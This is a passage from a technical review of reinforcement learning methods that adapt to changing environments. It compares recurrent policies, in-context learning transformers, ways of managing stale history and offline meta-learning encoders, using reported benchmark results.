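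An unsuitable model of change can be worse than no model. TRIO and CEMRL both scored far below SAC, which does not model change. TRIO fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that depends on an assumption about how strongly values at different times resemble each other. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor results to the difficulty of choosing that assumption. CEMRL has a similar problem with the number of clusters, since too few merge different contexts and too many complicate the model.

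SeCBAD's result is harder to explain, because the regime lengths matched its assumptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards fluctuated so much early in training that they were a poor signal of change. SeCBAD was also tested with the same memoryless encoder as most of the other methods, whereas Chen and colleagues had used a recurrent one, so the low score may reflect the change of encoder as well as the method.

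### Do plain recurrent policies do as well?

A recurrent policy doesn't need an explicit model of how the context changes. In principle it can learn any of the updates above, and the two-regime update requires it to remember only one number. Earlier papers often reported that recurrent policies performed poorly compared with specialised methods, but Ni and colleagues argued that much of this was due to poor implementation. They compared a carefully built recurrent agent with six specialised methods, including VariBAD. The recurrent agent learned faster and reached higher final performance in 18 of 21 environments.

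Agents performed better when the policy and the value estimate had separate recurrent networks, because sharing one hindered learning. Adding past rewards and other information to the input raised returns by up to 30%. Performance also depended on the length of history used in training and on the underlying learning algorithm. The best agents used algorithms that reuse stored experience.

These results don't settle the question for contexts that change during an episode. The meta-learning benchmarks kept the context fixed within each episode. Some of the other benchmarks hid quantities that vary from step to step, such as a robot's velocity, but the physical rules governing them stayed constant. The same limit applies to the recurrent agent AMAGO's good scores on the Actuator Inversion Benchmark.

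When the context changed within an episode, Chen and colleagues' recurrent policy did well if one step revealed the context but fell far behind SeCBAD if it took several. However, they trained the policy with PPO, which learns only from fresh data, and Ni and colleagues had outperformed an existing recurrent PPO agent with their own design. SeCBAD's advantage over a well-tuned recurrent policy could therefore be smaller than it was in these tests.

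On Meta-World, RL² averaged a 63.7% success rate, close to PEARL and SeCBAD. Results varied so much between runs that differences of a few points mean little. COREP and WISDOM did far better, with the largest gap on Door-Unlock, where RL² succeeded in only 5.8% of trials. A specialised method can thus outperform a plain recurrent one, but the advantage depends on which structure it adds.

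## Can a pretrained sequence model adapt through its history alone?

A sequence model trained on many tasks can often learn a new one from the history in its input, without any change to its weights. Some models can also adapt when the rules change partway through a run, but there is much less evidence for this, because most tests use tasks that are new to the model and then stay the same.

Researchers call this ability in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as solving new tasks without updating any parameters, by conditioning on extra input such as the history of actions and observations. "Context" here again means the model's input. The recurrent policies in the previous section are early examples. Most newer models are transformers, which can relate any entry in their input window to any other.

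### Three ways to train the model

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to imitate a learner instead of an expert. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) describes two steps:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms each learn a single task, and the researchers save the whole learning history, including the early failures.
2. A transformer learns to predict each action in these histories from everything that came before it.

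The learner acts better late in a history than early on, so a model that predicts its actions accurately has to reproduce the improvement. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) notes that the context window must cover more than one episode, because the improvement happens mostly between episodes. The distilled model learned from less data than the algorithm it imitated.

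The improvement doesn't always continue, even when the task stays the same. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Monotonic Improvement in In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that models trained on steadily improving histories did not improve in the same way at test time. One plausible reason is that the model also infers the learner's skill from the history. A few unlucky actions then make the history look like a beginner's, and the model predicts a beginner's next move. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem on two sets of small grid tasks by adding an estimate they call Context Value.

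A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) learns to predict the best action, whatever the learner did. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, trained a large one in three steps:

1. An expert demonstrator performs each task with varying amounts of random noise, so the data includes situations that an expert would normally avoid.
2. The researchers label each situation with the action that the demonstrator would have chosen without the noise.
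3. The model receives one situation and a shuffled set of transitions from the same task, and learns to predict the labelled action.

The right action depends on the task, so the model has to infer the task from the transitions. With $h$ for the history and $\pi_c^*$ for the best policy in context $c$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(a \mid s, h) = \sum_c b(c \mid h)\, \pi_c^*(a \mid s), \qquad b(c \mid h) \propto p(c) \prod_{(s,a,r,s') \in h} p(s', r \mid s, a, c).$$

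Drawing an action from this mixture amounts to posterior sampling, described in the previous section.

The third approach trains a policy with a long memory directly by reinforcement learning on many tasks, as RL² does, instead of by imitation. *AMAGO* (2023) made this practical for harder problems by learning from stored experience and relabeling goals in hindsight. If the agent was told to fetch a key but reached a door instead, training can treat the episode as a successful attempt to reach the door, so even a failed episode provides rewards to learn from. This let AMAGO learn to carry out many different instructions in randomly generated worlds where rewards are rare.

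Researchers disagree about which approach is best. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues consider distillation ineffective, and direct reinforcement learning effective but more resource-intensive. The results of Vintix II suggest that imitation can work well if the model imitates the best action.

### Vintix II on new but unchanging tasks

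Polubarov and colleagues trained Vintix II, a model with 928 million parameters, on about 710 million transitions from 209 tasks, including robot control, driving, and heating and cooling buildings. They held back another 46 tasks for testing. Scores are scaled so that random actions get 0% and the demonstrator gets 100%.

Given 2,500 transitions of expert demonstrations from an unseen task, Vintix II scored 102% in the driving domain, 100% and 92% in two control domains, and 78% in building energy management. Its predecessor, Vintix, used algorithm distillation. Vintix II improved on Vintix's scores by 63% in robot-arm tasks and 17% in two-handed manipulation, but only 4% in simulated walking and running with altered physics. Vintix II also had 3.2 times as much training data, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to its training recipe.

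These scores measure how well the model uses good examples, which is easier than learning what works by trial and error. Polubarov and colleagues also started the model with an empty history on the 209 training tasks. In most domains it improved over successive episodes, and in four it almost matched the demonstrator from the first episode.

The tasks in these tests did not change partway through, and the training recipe suggests that Vintix II would adapt slowly if they did. The formula for the belief above multiplies the contributions of the history's entries, so their order doesn't affect the result. Shuffling the history of an unchanging task therefore loses no information, and Polubarov and colleagues removed the signals that normally give a transformer each entry's position, so nothing in training favored giving recent entries more weight than old ones.

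The window holds about 4,000 transitions, and each new one replaces the oldest. If the window is full when the task changes, and transitions from both regimes are equally informative, the evidence for the new regime outweighs the evidence for the old one only after about 2,000 steps, when new transitions fill more than half the window. In the robot-arm tasks, whose episodes last 100 steps, the policy would act on the wrong belief for about 20 episodes.

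### When is an old entry still valid?

On a new task, more history normally helps because every entry reflects the same rules. After the rules change, some entries reflect the old rules, though they may become useful again if those rules return. The agent therefore has to infer both the current rules and which entries are still relevant to them.

Run and Ding propose a test for a single item of history. Let $h_t$ be the history in the window, $e$ one entry in it, and $Q_t$ the expected return under the rules in force at time $t$. The entry's value is

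$$\nu_t(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, Q_t(s_t, a_t \mid h_t) - Q_t(s_t, a_t \mid h_t \setminus \{e\}) \,\big],$$

the difference between what the policy earns with the entry in its window and what it earns without it. A positive value means that the entry helps, a negative one that it misleads.

For the robot with two gaits, the same history entry can either lower or raise the return. Suppose the robot shuffles because its history includes a slip on ice, and would stride without that entry. When the robot is back on concrete, the entry lowers its return from 10 to 4, so $\nu = -6$. When it reaches ice again, the entry raises its return from 0 to 7, so $\nu = +7$. Neither the entry's age nor the return it recorded determines its value.

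The test has two limitations. It requires knowing the return under the current rules, so researchers can apply it in a simulator but a deployed agent can't. It also removes only one entry at a time. If twenty outdated entries all point the same way, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each would score close to zero even though together they mislead the policy.

Run and Ding also list ways in which a policy can misuse old evidence. These are the ones that matter most here, with their names for them in brackets:

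| Failure | Symptom | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies old successes (stale imitation) | Good performance before the change, little or no recovery after it | Add high-return episodes from the old regime to the window |
| Old evidence outweighs new (context inertia) | New rewards arrive, but behaviour changes late | Lengthen the old history and keep the new evidence the same |
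| A memory search returns episodes from the wrong regime (retrieval contamination) | Retrieval helps on fixed tasks and hurts after a change | Compare with retrieval limited to the current regime |
| A summary omits the sign of change (compression loss) | Good average performance, but the agent misses rare changes | Put the decisive event back in its original form |
| Commands have changed meaning (action-token mismatch) | The right plan, but the wrong movements | Swap or rescale the actions partway through |
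| The agent discards evidence too soon (over-forgetting) | Slow recovery when an old regime returns | Bring the first regime back after a second one |

Most of these tests compare two windows that differ in one respect. Run and Ding, for example, measure sensitivity to outdated evidence by taking the return with only valid entries and subtracting the return with both valid and outdated entries. The two windows must otherwise match in length and format. The outdated entries should also come from behaviour that worked well under the old rules, since a policy can easily ignore entries from behaviour that worked badly. This comparison can distinguish a policy misled by old evidence from one that merely needs more new evidence, which a recovery curve alone can't do because both recover slowly.

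### How fast should old evidence fade?

If the rules drift steadily, a model can give each entry less weight as it ages. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analysed this idea mathematically for a regression problem, which involves prediction but no actions or rewards. The model sees 100 examples and predicts the output for a new input. Each output is a weighted sum of ten inputs, $y_i = w_i \cdot x_i$, and the true weights drift from one example to the next:

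$$w_i = \gamma\, w_{i-1} + e_i.$$

Here $e_i$ is random noise, and a $\gamma$ closer to 1 means that old examples stay relevant for longer. The model uses gated linear attention, which keeps a running summary $S_i$ of the examples:

$$S_i = \lambda S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top.$$

The last term is the contribution of the newest example, and $\lambda$ is a forgetting factor. An example that is $n$ steps old has its weight multiplied by $\lambda^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, all examples count equally.

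Qin and colleagues derived a formula for the model's error and showed, with some approximations, that the error is lowest for a $\lambda$ below 1. With their noise level, $\gamma = 0.95$ and inputs of unit variance, the formula gives a mean squared error of 1.03 for a model that always predicts zero. Weighting all 100 examples from the drifting task equally reduces this only to 0.98, whereas $\lambda = 0.9$, which halves an example's weight about every seven steps, reduces it to 0.67.

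The experiments also included two classical filters, LMS and RLS, which adapt by updating their weights after every example. At the same rate of drift, their errors were 1.01 and 0.89. Each filter kept one setting at every rate of drift, while the figure of 0.67 requires a $\lambda$ suited to this rate, so the comparison doesn't show that adapting through the input is generally better than updating weights.

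A constant $\lambda$ suits steady drift better than sudden change. When the rules change suddenly, the model should discard almost everything at once and then start accumulating evidence again. Full gated attention could do this because it computes a separate forgetting factor for each entry, but Qin and colleagues used a single constant for their proofs. Fading also removes evidence permanently, which is a disadvantage if the old rules return.

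*When Context Sticks* (2026) examined abrupt changes, again in prediction tasks without rewards. The context window contained examples of an earlier task followed by examples of a new one, and even a few misleading examples significantly worsened the predictions. The order of tasks during training affected how the transformers recovered.

Transformers seem able, in principle, to adapt through their history alone. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that they can approximate strategies designed for changing environments, learn to do so from data, and achieve nearly optimal dynamic regret. In the paper's experiments, they matched or outperformed algorithms designed for such environments. Slow adaptation in a particular model is therefore more likely to come from its training than from the architecture.

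### Rules that change during a run

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a language model, Llama 3.1, on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. Without further training, the model adapted to maps it had never encountered and to environments that changed. Rentschler and Roberts call their findings proof of concept, and Run and Ding view such small grid experiments the same way. Run and Ding want tests of whether a large model's stored memories remain valid after instructions or rewards change.

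Robots are a harder test because they have to adapt before they fall. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one transformer to control previously unseen legged and wheeled robots, using reinforcement learning on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated bodies. Each training episode had a practice period of random length, in which the policy could fall and restart any number of times, followed by a final trial. The policy's memory carried over between trials, so experience from a fall could improve later attempts.

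The policy runs 50 times a second. At each step it can directly access at most 255 recent steps, or about five seconds. Those steps contain information from earlier ones, so the policy can use about 18 seconds of history. RMA used half a second of history.

Liu and colleagues first tested the policy in simulation on models of ten real robots, with 1,000 environments for each. The score, from 0 to 1, measures the distance covered toward a goal.

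| Policy | TRON1, a biped without ankles | Average of ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network (GRU), same training | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Transformer given the robot's body plan, short memory | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Specialist trained on the target robot | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A long memory helped more here than a description of the robot's body, particularly on TRON1. But each robot's body stayed the same during these runs, so the scores measure how well the policy adapts to new robots rather than to changes in a robot's body during a run.

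The evidence on adapting to changes comes from real robots. In one trial, Liu and colleagues locked a knee of a walking four-legged robot. The policy had not been trained on three-legged robots. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and walked again after 2 to 3 seconds. The policy could directly access the last five seconds of history, so it recovered while about half of that history still came from before the knee locked.

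In another trial they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, and it began to walk. When they unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling. This is one of the few tests in which an old regime returns, although the robot may have reacted only to its wheels turning again, without using any memory of the earlier rolling. A robot with its lower legs cut off stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds before it began to walk by swinging its thighs widely.

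These trials show that such recoveries are possible, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often the policy failed to recover. The policy receives states and actions but no rewards, so it couldn't detect a change in the reward alone. Training it took 500 times as much computation as training a policy for a single robot.

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift Via Performing Lifelong In-Context Learning*, Xu, Li and Ren (2024) trained a transformer to infer a distribution over the best policy and sample actions from it. It clearly outperformed standard meta-reinforcement learning methods on tasks outside the training distribution. Despite the word "lifelong" in the title, this is evidence that the model can cope with unfamiliar tasks, not with a task that changes partway through. *Towards Unpredictable Worlds* (2025), by Wang, Cui and colleagues, is more relevant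 to changing tasks. Run and Ding cite it as a step toward training on such tasks and as an example of measuring return and recovery after each change.

### What to keep in the window

The simplest remedy is to keep only the latest entries in the history. This works when old regimes never return and the window is long enough to average out noise. Ideally, the cut would fall exactly at the change point. Researchers can make that cut in a simulator and compare the resulting score with the agent's score without it to measure how much the agent loses by misjudging which evidence is current.

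Truncating the history wastes a lot of exploration when regimes recur and each takes long to learn. Suppose an agent needs 10 episodes of exploration to find the exit of a maze, and the maze switches between several layouts. With a short window, the agent has to explore for 10 episodes after every switch. If it has stored one successful route for each layout, it can try those routes first, which takes at most one episode per route. With three stored routes, it finds the right one within three episodes. With more than ten, trying them in turn could take longer than exploring afresh, unless early observations reveal the current layout.

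Retrieval systems such as RA-DT and REGENT keep past experience in an external memory and copy selected parts into the context window. Choosing what to copy is difficult. Run and Ding point out that a search for similar situations can return episodes from the wrong regime, because the observations look the same after the reward changes. A search for high returns favours old successes that no longer work, and a search for recent episodes misses relevant older ones when an earlier regime comes back. They suggest combining several cues, including rewards, time and an estimate of the current regime. Even when the right memory is retrieved, the model may give more weight to something else in its window.

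Filtering removes unhelpful parts of a history, either from the training data or from the input. The obvious rule, dropping episodes with low returns, can hide a change in the environment, because the failures just after the change may be the only sign of it.

Compression replaces the history with a short summary. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) tested this on a standard problem in which a learner gets advice from several experts and must work out whom to follow. A transformer that carried its summary forward as a few learned vectors had lower regret than an otherwise identical one whose summary was limited to words from a vocabulary. It also did better than two much larger language models that kept written notes between rounds.

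The vectors stored a running score for each expert, as the classical algorithm for this problem does. This score is a good summary while the best expert stays the same. After a change, an expert with a large lead keeps it for many rounds, and the score does not show which part of the lead is recent. Run and Ding suggest compressing old history but leaving recent events uncompressed, so that a single contradictory result remains visible.

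All four remedies control what reaches the model, but the model must still resolve any conflict left in its window. Run and Ding therefore recommend training on windows that contain evidence from both before and after a change, where the correct action depends on the newer rules. Otherwise, the model has no training examples in which ignoring a successful old episode was correct.

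## What training data prepares a policy for change?

The data used to train a context-conditioned policy should cover the contexts in which it will be used, although too wide a range can make the policy worse. Varying the context during training episodes also seems to help, but the main evidence comes from tests in which the context stayed fixed. When a policy is trained on recordings instead of in a simulator, the context encoder may learn the data collector's behavior rather than the conditions in which the data was collected.

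### How wide should the range of contexts be?

Policies usually perform better in contexts between those they trained on than in contexts beyond them. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) trained a simulated two-legged robot carrying a 2 kg payload at the centre of its body or 0.6 m away in either direction. The policy received the payload's position as an input. It scored 114 when the payload was within 0.4 m of the centre, mostly at positions not used in training. With the payload beyond the training range, it scored −10 on one side and −48 on the other.

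Training examples constrain a network's output on both sides of a context that lies within the training range, but on only one side of a context outside it. A better context encoder doesn't solve this. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that a context outside the range produces a latent that the policy has never received.

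Mráz and Biedenkapp warn that training on too broad a range of contexts may make an agent unlearn good behaviour, since some contexts may require opposite solutions. On CartPole, they varied the number of pole lengths used in training from 1 to 61. Scores peaked at about three lengths and were noticeably lower with 31 or 61, even though the range was the same. This result concerns the number of contexts sharing a fixed amount of training, but a wider range could also spread that training thinly.

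Automatic domain randomisation adjusts the range of each simulation parameter during training. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Training starts in a single simulated environment. The algorithm widens a parameter's range when the policy does well at the edge of that range, and narrows it when the policy does badly there. The policy therefore meets harder conditions only after it can handle easier ones. Even with this training, a policy without memory or context input can't handle a motor that may be wired backwards, because the two wirings require opposite actions and the policy can't tell which one it has.

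### Generating data for contexts nobody visited

Sometimes engineers can train in only a few contexts, for example because each one requires a new piece of hardware. If they know the equations of motion, they can calculate roughly what would have happened in a slightly different context. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, do this for individual transitions. Suppose an agent in context $c_0$ moved to state $s'$ and received reward $r$. For a nearby context $c_0 + \Delta c$, their method estimates

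$$\bar{s}' = s' + \frac{\partial s'}{\partial c}\,\Delta c, \qquad \bar{r} = r + \frac{\partial r}{\partial c}\,\Delta c + \frac{\partial r}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial c}\,\Delta c.$$

The new state is the old state plus the change in context times the state's sensitivity to context. The reward changes both because the context affects it directly and because the agent ends up in a slightly different state.

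The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces the true rewards and transitions with the estimated ones.

A one-dimensional version of one of their test environments shows how accurate the estimates are. The next state is $s + a + c$ and the reward is $s' \cdot c$. In the training context, 0.5, an agent at 0 that takes action 1 reaches 1.5 and earns 0.75. For context 0.6, the method estimates the next state exactly, at 1.6, and gives a reward of 0.95 instead of 0.96. For context 0.7, it gives a reward of 1.15 instead of 1.19, so doubling the distance from the training context quadruples the error, from 0.01 to 0.04. Chapman and colleagues also prove that, under smoothness conditions and a limit on the discount factor, the error in a whole policy's estimated value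 grows at most with the square of this distance.

The experiments compared three agents, all based on soft actor-critic. One trained only in the original context, one also used the generated data, and one trained in real nearby contexts, which is ordinary domain randomisation over a small range. On a pendulum task with varying gravity and goals, the agent with generated data consistently outperformed the original-context agent. It did about as well as the agent with real data, and much better at some goals. On HalfCheetah, where the context was a target speed, generated and real data both kept performance nearly constant for targets between 0 and 2, while the original-context agent got worse. However, the original-context agent did best for targets above 2.6. On Ant, where the context was a direction, generated data matched real data for most directions but not all.

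In the HalfCheetah and Ant tests, only the reward depended on the context, so they don't show whether the method can predict how a complex robot would move with, say, a heavier body. The method also requires that the agent can observe the context, and that the context has continuous values and stays fixed during each episode. It can't generate data for two swapped motor cables, because no small change leads from one wiring to the other.

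### Changing the context during training episodes

Domain randomisation normally changes the context only between episodes, though RMA's training also redrew it mid-episode. Mráz and Biedenkapp tested several ways of changing the context within episodes:

- **Sinusoidal:** the context follows $c_t = c_0 + A \sin(\omega t)$, so it sweeps back and forth around its starting value.
- **Piecewise constant:** it stays fixed for a random time, then switches to another value from a set.
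- **Drift:** it moves by a constant amount $\delta$ per step and turns back at the edge of the range.
- **Random walk:** it moves by a small random amount at each step, within bounds.
- **Sudden jumps:** it moves by a large random amount at random times.

The experiments varied pole length on CartPole, payload position on the two-legged walker, and the sideways position of a payload on a simulated racing car that the policy steered from images. The table gives average final scores (interquartile means, rounded) over contexts inside and outside the training range. "Shown" means that the policy received the current context as an input.

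| Schedule in training | CartPole, shown | CartPole, hidden | Walker, shown | Walker, hidden | Car, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed within each episode | 429 | 410 | 31 | 92 | 104 |
| Sinusoidal | 463 | 410 | 151 | 112 | 361 |
| Piecewise constant | 456 | 463 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Drift | 450 | 410 | 114 | 122 | 154 |
| Random walk | 462 | 406 | 112 | 76 | 376 |
| Sudden jumps | 458 | 427 | 98 | 122 | 592 |

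On CartPole and Walker, every schedule beat fixed contexts when the policy received the context. When the context was hidden, the results were mixed, and no schedule was best everywhere. In the car environment, policies that received the context drove well earlier in training but had failed by the end under every schedule. When the car's payload moved lengthwise instead of sideways, only three of nine schedules beat fixed contexts.

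The table probably exaggerates the benefit. Mráz and Biedenkapp tried several settings for each schedule and reported the one with the best final test score, but the fixed baseline had no such settings to choose from. Part of the gain comes from avoiding a late decline. The walker trained with fixed contexts and given the payload's position peaked at 134 before falling to 31, while the one trained with the sinusoidal schedule peaked at 193 and finished at 151.

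It is also unclear why the schedules help. They did not make agents explore more, since agents on CartPole visited between 6.5% and 6.8% of the possible states under every schedule. Mráz and Biedenkapp conclude that the order in which agents encounter contexts keeps the policy from specialising too narrowly. On the walker, the gain may simply come from training on more contexts, because a moving payload passes through positions between the three used in the fixed baseline. On CartPole, however, adding more fixed contexts did not produce the same gain.

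All these tests held the context fixed within each episode, so they measure whether varied training helps a policy in unfamiliar but constant conditions, not whether it recovers when conditions change partway through. The CartPole and Walker policies also had no memory, so the experiment can't show whether such training teaches an agent to discard outdated evidence.

### Two tasks that the recordings cannot tell apart

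Offline meta-reinforcement learning trains a context-conditioned policy from a fixed set of recordings, usually one dataset for each task. The agent can't try anything new during training, so it depends on what the data collectors happened to do.

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor. The reward is at the left end in task L and at the right end in task R. Someone has trained a separate agent for each task and recorded its behavior. The agent for task L always walks left and the agent for task R always walks right, so both always find the reward.

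| | Reward at the left end | Reward at the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from task L | 1 | never visited |
| Recordings from task R | never visited | 1 |

The recordings fit a single task with rewards at both ends as well as they fit two different tasks. An encoder can still sort them perfectly by direction of travel. But if the robot is deployed in task R and happens to walk left, the encoder infers task L. The missing reward at the left end should correct this, but no recording contains an unrewarded visit to either end, so the encoder had no example of this to learn from.

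Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, call this problem MDP ambiguity. Data are ambiguous if one environment, explored by two different policies, could have produced the datasets of two different tasks. Even infinite data of this kind would not resolve the ambiguity. They prove that there is no ambiguity if, for every pair of tasks, the two datasets share a state and action for which the tasks give different results. In the corridor, it would be enough for both datasets to include visits to the left end.

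The condition suggests how to collect data. In each task, engineers can record agents trained on the other tasks as well as the agent trained on that task. If the tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward functions are known, engineers can get the same effect by copying existing recordings between tasks and recalculating the rewards. For example, they can copy a leftward walk from task L into the data for task R and change its reward to 0, which is what it would have earned there.

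Dorfman and colleagues tested this with a version of VariBAD that learns from recordings. In one task, a four-legged robot had to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle. When trained with relabelled rewards, the robot searched along the semicircle in the first episode and walked straight to the goal in the second, although the recorded agents had mostly walked to their own goals. In a simpler version with a point-like robot and no relabelling, the agent's belief placed the goal wherever it first reached the semicircle, as the corridor example predicts. Relabelling made little difference when every step revealed the task, as when HalfCheetah had to match a target speed.

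The variety of the recordings mattered more than the learning algorithm. The four-legged robot averaged a return of 172 after training on recorded episodes that started from many places, but 99 when they all started from one. Switching to CQL, a method designed for learning from recordings, raised these averages to 176 and 112.

### Training the encoder to ignore the data collector

Data can satisfy this condition and still mislead an encoder. *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2024) notes that if each task's recordings cover only a narrow set of behaviours, the encoder tends to overfit to the policy that collected them. Several methods try to prevent this by changing the data the encoder learns from.

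*FOCAL* (2020) introduced a simple objective that groups latents by dataset. For two latents $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

$$\begin{cases} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 & \text{if they come from the same task} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\beta}{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^n + \epsilon} & \text{if they come from different tasks,} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$, $n$ and the small number $\epsilon$ are constants. This pulls latents from the same task together and pushes others apart. Any difference between the datasets can reduce the loss, including the direction of travel.

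CORRO (2022) removes that shortcut. It takes a real transition and generates alternatives with the same state and action but the reward and next state that other tasks would produce. The encoder must pick out the real transition, which it can do only from the reward and next state. CSRO (2023) keeps FOCAL's loss but adds a penalty on how much information the latent contains about states and actions.

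Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, show how these methods are related. Let $M$ be the task and $Z$ the latent. Let $X_b$ be the recorded states and actions, which mostly reflect the data collector, and $X_t$ the resulting states and rewards, which reflect the environment. Write $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The latent reveals an amount $B = I(Z; X_b)$ about the collector's behaviour and, once that behaviour is known, a further amount $E = I(Z; X_t \mid X_b)$ about its results. Li and colleagues prove that, up to a constant,

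$$E \;\le\; I(Z; M) \;\le\; E + B.$$

CORRO maximises the left side, FOCAL maximises the right, and CSRO maximises a mixture. In the corridor, an encoder that uses only the direction of travel gets a full bit for $B$ and so a perfect score under FOCAL. It also gets a full bit for $I(Z; M)$, so the middle quantity doesn't penalise the shortcut either. The left side is zero because every recorded visit to an end earns the same reward, so a better objective can't make up for the missing recordings.

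Li and colleagues' method, UNICORN, combines FOCAL's loss with a decoder that predicts the next state and reward from the latent, state and action. They trained each method on 20 tasks and tested it on 20 others. The table shows average returns, first when the agent inferred the task from data gathered by a familiar kind of collector, then when agents trained for various tasks had gathered the data. Prompt-DT is a transformer that receives a recorded trajectory in its input window.

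| Method | HalfCheetah, direction | Ant, direction | Walker, physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 1186 → 861 | 217 → 173 | 308 → 286 |
| CORRO | 704 → 245 | 148 → 120 | 277 → 213 |
| CSRO | 1180 → 458 | 276 → 233 | 310 → 279 |
| UNICORN | 1307 → 1296 | 267 → 236 | 419 → 407 |
| Prompt-DT | 1176 → −25 | 1 → 0 | 185 → 156 |

On HalfCheetah, Prompt-DT performed well with familiar collectors but failed completely with unfamiliar ones, so it had evidently learned to rely on the collector's behaviour. UNICORN performed almost as well with unfamiliar collectors as with familiar ones. For most methods, performance dropped less on Walker, where the physics affects nearly every transition and recordings from different tasks are easier to compare.

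The results only partly fit the theory. Li and colleagues argue that CORRO should withstand a change of collector better than FOCAL, but it lost 65% of its return on HalfCheetah, compared with 27% for FOCAL. They attribute CORRO's failure in further tests with narrower or random data to its generator, which has to produce results for actions that may be missing from a task's recordings.

### DORA: recordings for dynamics that change mid-episode

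These methods usually collect some data in the new task before they act, which assumes the task will stay the same. FOCAL's encoder also ignores the order of transitions, so it can't distinguish recent evidence from old. *Debiased Offline Representation Learning for Fast Online Adaptation in Non-stationary Dynamics* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents DORA, which is designed for physics that changes during an episode. Its recurrent encoder receives only the last 8 steps of states and actions.

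One part of DORA's loss pulls each latent toward the average for its own task and away from the averages for other tasks. The other part is meant to remove information about the collector's actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big( p(z \mid \tau_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}) \big).$$

This penalises the encoder for changing the latent after one more action and its result. VariBAD's objective contains the same kind of penalty. In recorded runs, DORA's latent followed almost every real change promptly, although such a penalty might be expected to slow its response.

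In the tests, gravity, joint damping or body mass changed every 50 steps, to values up to 20% outside the training range. The table compares scores when the physics stayed constant within the training range with scores when it changed, averaged over five training runs. Zhang and colleagues adapted ESCP, a method for sudden changes, to learn from recordings.

| Method | HalfCheetah, gravity | Double pendulum, gravity | Walker, gravity | Hopper, gravity |
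|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 52 → 50 | 75 → 9 | 17 → 18 | 34 → 21 |
| CORRO | 57 → 54 | 77 → 70 | 44 → 34 | 77 → 53 |
| Prompt-DT | 50 → 24 | 35 → 11 | 26 → 14 | 42 → 16 |
| ESCP, offline version | 78 → 65 | 97 → 86 | 53 → 27 | 79 → 54 |
| DORA | 86 → 72 | 100 → 97 | 67 → 40 | 75 → 50 |

DORA had the highest score with changing physics on five of the six tasks, including two not shown here. ESCP led on the sixth, Hopper, but its lead was well within the variation between runs. DORA still lost about 40% of its score on Walker, though part of that loss may come from the values outside the training range.

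Each of DORA's training datasets came from one environment with constant physics, but the agent still adapted to changes within an episode. It could do this because its window is short, so 8 steps after a change the window contains only evidence from after the change. A context that takes longer to infer would need a longer window, and the encoder would then need training on windows that mix evidence from before and after a change. DORA's encoder, like RMA's, doesn't receive rewards as input, so it can't detect when the goal moves.

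### Beyond the recorded contexts

Recent work uses learned models to extend the recordings. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a transformer to predict how states and rewards evolve, and read the latent from it. They then use the model to generate imagined experience for the policy, starting each run with a recorded segment that provides evidence about the current task. The method also lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't support. It outperformed earlier methods on unfamiliar tasks and on tasks with rare rewards.

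Imagined experience can also expose the policy to latents outside the training range. Li and colleagues tried this by adding random noise to UNICORN's latents. They trained Ant on 20 neighbouring directions and tested it on the rest. Only the version with noisy latents achieved a positive return.

Jeong and colleagues choose the direction of the shift instead of leaving it to chance. Their method, PLATO, assumes that unfamiliar tasks tend to lie farther from the centre of the training latents. It moves each latent $z$ outward:

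$$z^{\text{new}} = z + \alpha\,\sigma \left(\frac{d}{\bar d}\right)^{2} n.$$

Here $d$ is the latent's distance from the centre, $\bar d$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances, $n$ is the outward direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. A latent twice as far out as average moves four times as far as an average one, so latents near the edge move the most. Several learned models then predict what would happen in the imagined task, and the policy learns from each step with weight $1/(1 + \lambda u)$, where $u$ measures how much the models disagree and $\lambda$ sets how strongly disagreement lowers the weight.

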